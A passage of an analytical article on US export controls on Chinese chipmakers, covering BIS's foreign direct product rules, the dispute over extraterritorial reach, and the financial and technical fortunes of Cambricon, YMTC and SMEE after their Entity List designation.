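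JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* describes the three original ways to overcome the presumption:

- A chip designer that BIS has approved or authorized attests that the chip is below the performance threshold.
- The foundry packages the chip outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, and verifies how many transistors it has.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list verifies the transistor count.

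The transistor count is a rough measure of a chip's power, but the foundry or packager can check it without relying on the customer's word.

On 19 November 2026, BIS reduced the ways that designers in countries for which advanced chips need a license can overcome the presumption (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects designers that BIS has not approved or authorized, and their options depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reported that the US government had sharply cut back the approved-packager route to stop Chinese firms from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. The article also described concern about the effect on Samsung's foundry business and South Korean packaging companies.

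The presumption mainly supports the advanced computing rule, because it concerns how powerful a chip is. It helps with footnote 4 only indirectly, by making foundries look more closely at who designed the chip. It does little about disguised orders for older or weaker chips, where footnote 4 adds most to the other controls.

A Chinese company can also rent computing power from powerful chips in a foreign data center without taking delivery of them, and a rule built around the supply of goods doesn't fit this arrangement well. The November 2026 rule therefore requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere if the supplier knows the data center will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, whether or not those companies are on the Entity List.

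### The dispute over extraterritorial reach

Governments have argued about this kind of jurisdiction for decades. A country can normally regulate what happens on its own territory and what its own citizens and companies do. Neither ground applies to the United States when a Taiwanese foundry ships a Taiwanese-made chip to Beijing. The American connection is that American know-how helped produce one of the foundry's machines.

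European governments raised a similar objection in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment made using American technology. The governments argued that goods and technology have no nationality, and the administration lifted the restrictions that November. The Chinese government calls the current practice "long-arm jurisdiction". Under rules issued in January 2021, its commerce ministry can order companies not to comply with foreign laws that it considers unjustified. A company operating in China could therefore face contradictory orders, and under the EAR, complying with US rules does not remove any obligation under foreign law.

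Another objection is commercial. If using one American-derived machine lets Washington restrict whom a factory can supply, the factory has a reason to look for alternatives. An advanced foundry would find it extremely difficult to replace every essential machine today, but broader rules give it more reason to try.

In its December 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued in reply that the purpose of the Export Control Reform Act includes restricting the products of American technology, software and commodities when they could undermine national security. It added that foreign direct product (FDP) rules cover foreign goods only for specific combinations of items, destinations, users and uses. This is a reasonable defense of BIS's authority under American law, but it doesn't establish that other governments must accept that authority.

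The practical argument for covering foreign-made goods is stronger. If the restrictions applied only to goods shipped from the United States, Cambricon could still order chips made with American technology from Taiwan. American suppliers would lose business with little effect on Cambricon. This is a good reason to want allied governments to adopt similar controls, but it is less clearly a reason for the United States to impose its own controls on companies in those countries.

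BIS has sometimes deferred to allies' own export controls. One provision makes certain foreign lithography equipment for advanced chip production subject to the EAR if it contains any controlled US content. It does not apply if the exporting country has put the equipment on its own control list, as Japan did in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024. Footnote 4, as BIS wrote it in October 2022, has no comparable exemption. A Japanese or Dutch company whose product meets both tests needs an American license to supply Cambricon, even if its own government has approved the sale.

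## What happened to YMTC, Cambricon and SMEE

Cambricon and YMTC both lost money in 2023, the first full year after the listing, and reported record profits in 2026. SMEE is not publicly traded and publishes no comparable accounts.

Cambricon's figures below come from its stock exchange filings, including *2025年度业绩快报公告* (寒武纪 [Cambricon], 2026), an early statement of its 2025 results. YMTC's figures come from *YMTC parent seeks 33 billion yuan in Shanghai IPO after profit surge* (Nordqvist, 2026), which took them from the prospectus of YMTC's parent company, CCSH. The prospectus's figures start in 2023.

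| Billion yuan | Cambricon revenue | Cambricon net profit | YMTC parent revenue | YMTC parent net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.72 | −0.82 | – | – |
| 2022 | 0.73 | −1.26 | – | – |
| 2023 | 0.71 | −0.85 | 18.74 | −19.18 |
| 2024 | 1.17 | −0.45 | 45.20 | 6.77 |
| 2025 | 6.50 | 2.06 | 63.18 | 14.21 |
| 2026 | 9.53 (nine months) | 3.72 (nine months) | 47.04 (three months) | 33.38 (three months) |

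### Cambricon

Before the listing, the Taiwanese foundry TSMC made Cambricon's advanced processors, including the Siyuan 370, a 7-nanometer chip launched in 2021. Footnote 4 cut off that supply. The performance thresholds in the October 2022 controls probably would not have cut off the Siyuan 370. BIS multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of those operations, and set the threshold at 4,800. The Siyuan 370's advertised peak of 256 trillion 8-bit operations a second gives a figure of 2,048.

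This is the clearest case of the December rule stopping something that the October rules allowed. The December rule matters less for Cambricon's newer, more powerful chips, because the tighter thresholds BIS set in October 2023 would probably have prevented TSMC from making them anyway.

Financial damage from the listing is harder to find. Cambricon's worst loss came in 2022, almost all of it before the listing took effect on 16 December. In 2023 its revenue barely changed and its loss shrank, partly because it cut its research staff from about 1,200 to about 750. It may have made those cuts because it lost its foundry, because it had lost two billion yuan in two years, or both.

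Cambricon's annual reports since the listing have warned in general terms, without putting a figure on the harm, that the listing threatens the stability of its supply chain because some suppliers are hard to replace. By the end of 2025 the company was hiring again, and its *2025年年度报告* (2026) lists 887 research staff among 1,107 employees. It also says that Cambricon closed its Hong Kong subsidiary that year and set up two new ones, including one in Hohhot. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, the listing does not automatically cover the new subsidiaries.

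Press reports identify SMIC, China's largest foundry, as Cambricon's main manufacturer since Cambricon lost access to TSMC. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026, using SMIC's 7-nanometer process. It also reported that only about one in five of the chips made for Cambricon's best products worked. Cambricon called media reports about its products, customers and capacity misleading. SMIC has been on the Entity List since 2020, so BIS has little leverage to make it follow footnote 4.

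Cambricon has since recovered strongly. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 rose 107 percent to 9.53 billion yuan and its net profit rose 131 percent to 3.72 billion, according to Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) links the company's earlier surge to the license requirement that Washington imposed in April 2025 on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The requirement surely helped, but it can't have started the surge, because Cambricon's revenue in the first quarter of 2025 was already about 1.1 billion yuan, more than forty times the figure a year earlier.

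Cambricon's balance sheet suggests supply is still a problem. Its inventories rose from 1.77 billion yuan at the end of 2024 to 4.94 billion at the end of 2025, according to 环球网's *寒武纪2025年净利20.59亿元首度扭亏 拟分红6.32亿元* (2026). By the end of September 2026 they had reached 11.67 billion, more than the company's revenue for the year to that point.

Companies record inventory at cost, so Cambricon's inventory is larger relative to its sales than the book value suggests. *寒武纪首次年度盈利 营收同比增453%* (严) gives a gross margin of 55 percent for 2025. At that margin, the goods Cambricon sold in the first nine months of 2026 cost it roughly 4.3 billion yuan, so its inventory would cover about two years of sales at the same pace.

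It isn't clear how much of this stock is finished chips. Cambricon may be stockpiling wafers and memory in case of further controls, or it may have processors waiting for a missing part. The most likely one is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packaged alongside AI processors. The United States has restricted its sale to China since December 2024, and Downing (2026) notes in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* that no Chinese company yet makes it in volume. Cambricon is also paying suppliers earlier. 李 (2026) reports in *AI芯片需求持续释放，寒武纪Q3营收同比增长104.47%，净利润增147.74%* that its prepayments rose from 745 million yuan to 3.04 billion in nine months, and warns that the company still has to turn the stock into sales.

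Cambricon's orders make weak demand a less likely explanation for the growing stockpile. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has placed preorders for about 200,000 Cambricon chips, and Caixin Global cites industry executives who describe persistent shortages of manufacturing capacity and low yields across Chinese AI-chip makers. According to figures from the research firm IDC, reported in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings as homegrown computing push* (Zhang, 2026), Cambricon had 5 percent of China's data-center AI-chip market in the first half of 2026, which works out to about 100,000 chips. At that rate, ByteDance's preorders alone would take about a year to fill.

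Cambricon aims for at least 100 billion yuan in revenue over 2026 to 2028 (郑, 2026, *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元*). If the fourth quarter matches the third, 2026 will contribute about 13 billion. Annual sales would then have to average more than three times that in 2027 and 2028, which would require far more manufacturing capacity than the company seems to have now.

### YMTC

YMTC's two best-known setbacks happened before the listing. The Wall Street Journal reported around 12 October 2022 that American toolmakers, including KLA and Lam Research, had paused support for equipment at YMTC and were withdrawing staff. Nikkei Asia reported on 17 October that Apple had put its plan to buy YMTC's memory on hold. According to a Nikkei article republished by KrASIA (2026), Apple had already finished verifying the chips but suspended the plan because of political pressure in Washington. That article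 misdates the Entity listing to October 2022, which makes Apple's decision look like a result of it.

The toolmakers were responding to the controls of 7 October, which covered factories making NAND with 128 or more layers. According to Caixin Global (2026), YMTC had been mass-producing 128-layer chips since 2021 and began making 232-layer chips in 2022. Its advanced production was therefore already cut off from most American equipment. The December listing extended the restrictions to ordinary parts and to YMTC's older products.

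The day after the announcement, the market research firm TrendForce predicted that the listing could force YMTC out of the market for 3D NAND (flash memory with vertically stacked cells) by 2024. The first months seemed to support this. In January 2023 the South China Morning Post reported that YMTC was cutting about a tenth of its workforce. YMTC's parent company lost 19.18 billion yuan that year, more than its revenue.

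But 2023 was a bad year for every large memory maker. SK Hynix, which faced no such restrictions at home in South Korea, reported an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won. 财经杂志's *长存控股闯关IPO*, citing the prospectus, gives YMTC's gross margin as 5.45 percent, which is what one would expect from a young manufacturer with expensive factories during a price collapse. The controls and the listing probably lowered the margin further by disrupting YMTC's expansion, but their effect can't be separated from the slump's in the accounts.

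TrendForce's prediction was wrong. YMTC introduced another generation of its technology in 2024 and is now moving toward chips with more than 300 layers. Analysts put its share of the NAND market at about 5 percent in 2022. By the second quarter of 2026 it had 14 percent of global shipments, third behind Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Counterpoint Research estimates cited by Caixin Global. It ranks lower by revenue because it sells more consumer products and fewer of the expensive drives used in data centers.

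YMTC's first two production phases can process about 160,000 wafers a month and are running at full capacity. A third, due to start production by the end of 2026, is designed to add 100,000. *China's YMTC aims to become the world's largest NAND maker* (Tom's Hardware) cites a report that the company hopes to overtake both of its larger rivals by the end of 2027.

YMTC's market share is better evidence of its technology than its 2026 profits are. 财经杂志 reports that YMTC's average NAND price in the first quarter was 173 percent above the 2025 average. The parent's revenue that quarter was about three times its 2025 quarterly average, so higher prices account for nearly all of the increase, and sales volume probably rose by only about a tenth. Prices rose because AI data centers need enormous amounts of storage and the large manufacturers had cut investment in NAND during the slump.

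On 21 August 2026 the Shanghai Stock Exchange accepted CCSH's application to raise 33 billion yuan. Acceptance starts the exchange's review but does not approve the sale. CCSH plans to spend 20.8 billion yuan on upgrading production lines and 12.2 billion on research. The offering is not a rescue, since CCSH earned slightly more than 33 billion yuan in the first quarter.

The prospectus still lists American controls as a risk to purchases of key machines and spare parts and to sales abroad. Caijing magazine points out that the company ranks geopolitical friction third among its special risks, behind the need for constant heavy investment and the danger of falling memory prices. However, a company selling shares has reasons to present the risks in that order.

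YMTC is trying to reduce its dependence on foreign machines. It plans to buy as much as 70 percent of the equipment for its fourth factory from Chinese suppliers, a much larger share than in its existing plants, according to Wang (2026), in *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab*. The remaining 30 percent may matter more than its size suggests, because a single missing machine can hold up a production line. Li (2026), in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*, notes that advanced NAND still depends on foreign equipment. Manufacturers have to etch narrow, very deep holes through hundreds of layers and then inspect them for defects, and American and Japanese companies lead in both kinds of tool.

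### The Pentagon's list

YMTC also returned to the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, as DIGITIMES's *YMTC, CXMT relisting shows US-China tech controls are moving beyond chips* (2026) reports. In February the department had issued and then withdrawn a version that left out YMTC and the DRAM maker Changxin (CXMT).

This list does not require anyone to get an export license. From 30 June 2026 it bars the Pentagon from contracting directly with listed companies, and a year later the ban extends to buying their goods through other suppliers, with an exception for components. YMTC mostly sells components, so the separate federal ban on products containing its chips, due in December 2027, should affect it more. The military designation can also discourage customers and investors who may legally deal with the company. According to KrASIA, CCSH's prospectus does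 not address the designation.

### SMEE

When BIS listed SMEE, the company's best lithography machine for making chips was rated for 90-nanometer features, generations behind ASML's. SMEE was stronger in the less demanding machines used to package finished chips, and had delivered its first model for advanced packaging in February 2022.

SMEE's progress since then is hard to establish. Chinese state media reported in August 2023 that SMEE would deliver a 28-nanometer machine by the end of the year. That December, Zhangjiang Group, an SMEE shareholder, announced that the company had developed such a machine, then removed the statement. In September 2024, a catalogue from China's industry ministry listed a Chinese lithography machine with a resolution of 65 nanometers or better, without naming its maker. In December 2025, Chinese media reported that SMEE had won an order worth about 110 million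 yuan for a scanner, a fraction of what ASML charges for the immersion machines used in advanced factories.

There is good evidence that SMEE is still selling machines, but no confirmed delivery of a 28-nanometer scanner that a factory uses for volume production. SMEE may no longer be the leading Chinese candidate to supply one. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing an immersion machine from another Shanghai company, Yuliangsheng.

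The listing probably made SMEE's work harder by restricting its access to American components. However, the October controls had already restricted supplies for making chip equipment in China, and SMEE was far behind before either rule existed. ASML and its suppliers took many years to build an immersion scanner, even without export controls.

### China's response

On 16 December 2022, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls. It promised necessary measures to protect Chinese companies but did not announce a specific countermeasure against the listings.

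China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization on 12 December, three days before BIS announced the additions. The complaint challenged the October controls, although it is sometimes described as a response to this rule. The United States replied that the WTO was not the right place to discuss national security.

China's action against Micron, YMTC's American competitor, was more plausibly retaliation. Chinese regulators opened a security review of Micron in March 2023 and in May barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying its products. Many observers saw this as a response to American chip policy, and it helped Chinese memory makers. The regulators cited network security and never linked the ban to YMTC's listing, so the connection is plausible but unproven. The evidence of retaliation is much stronger for China's ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the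 United States, which came one day after the American chip rules of December 2024.

### Held back or protected?

Economic research gives some support to the case that listings hurt their targets, although the best evidence concerns suppliers. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, matched American export controls on Chinese companies with data on their suppliers, then compared the affected American suppliers with others. Affected suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including customers that BIS had not targeted. The suppliers' shares fell about 2.5 percent relative to what the market would predict, a combined loss of about \$130 billion, and their profits, borrowing and employment also fell.

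A listing therefore breaks supply relationships, and the damage spreads beyond the named company. The study found no sign that the suppliers replaced their lost business by moving supply chains to the United States or its allies. It covers many listings and does not measure changes in the Chinese companies' output, so it can't show how much YMTC or Cambricon lost.

Others argue the opposite, that American policy gave Chinese companies a protected home market. TrendForce's *China GPU Race Intensifies* describes the curbs on Nvidia as creating unprecedented opportunities for Chinese chipmakers. IDC's figures fit this well, since Nvidia's share of the Chinese market was down to 34 percent in the first half of 2026. I think this is largely right about Cambricon's market, but the protection comes from the separate controls on advanced chips, which stop Nvidia from selling its best products to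 ByteDance. Because the listing stops TSMC from making chips for Cambricon, it makes Cambricon less able to take the business that Nvidia loses.

The argument is weaker still for YMTC, because the United States has not stopped Samsung or SK Hynix from selling ordinary NAND in China. CXMT, which BIS had not listed as of September 2025, has had the same boom, with revenue in the third quarter of 2026 up 613 percent to 118.7 billion yuan. CXMT makes a different kind of memory, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that YMTC would have prospered in 2026 whether or not it was on the list.

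Chinese government support complicates both readings. Direct subsidies made up only about 123 million yuan of Cambricon's 3.72 billion yuan profit in the first nine months of 2026, but that excludes state support for its manufacturers and customers. YMTC has depended on the state much more heavily. The two phases of China's national chip investment fund together own about 23 percent of its parent, and the second phase invested 12.9 billion yuan in early 2023, when YMTC was losing money and had just lost its American suppliers. A private company might not have survived that year. To the extent that state money offset the harm from the listing, YMTC's later results understate that harm.

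The listing helped create a protected market for Chinese makers of chip equipment. Before buying even the best American machine, YMTC now has to consider whether the supplier will be allowed to deliver it, and to repair it and sell parts for it in five years' time, so a somewhat worse Chinese machine may be the safer purchase. Without the listing, many of the orders for YMTC's fourth factory would probably have gone to companies like Lam Research.
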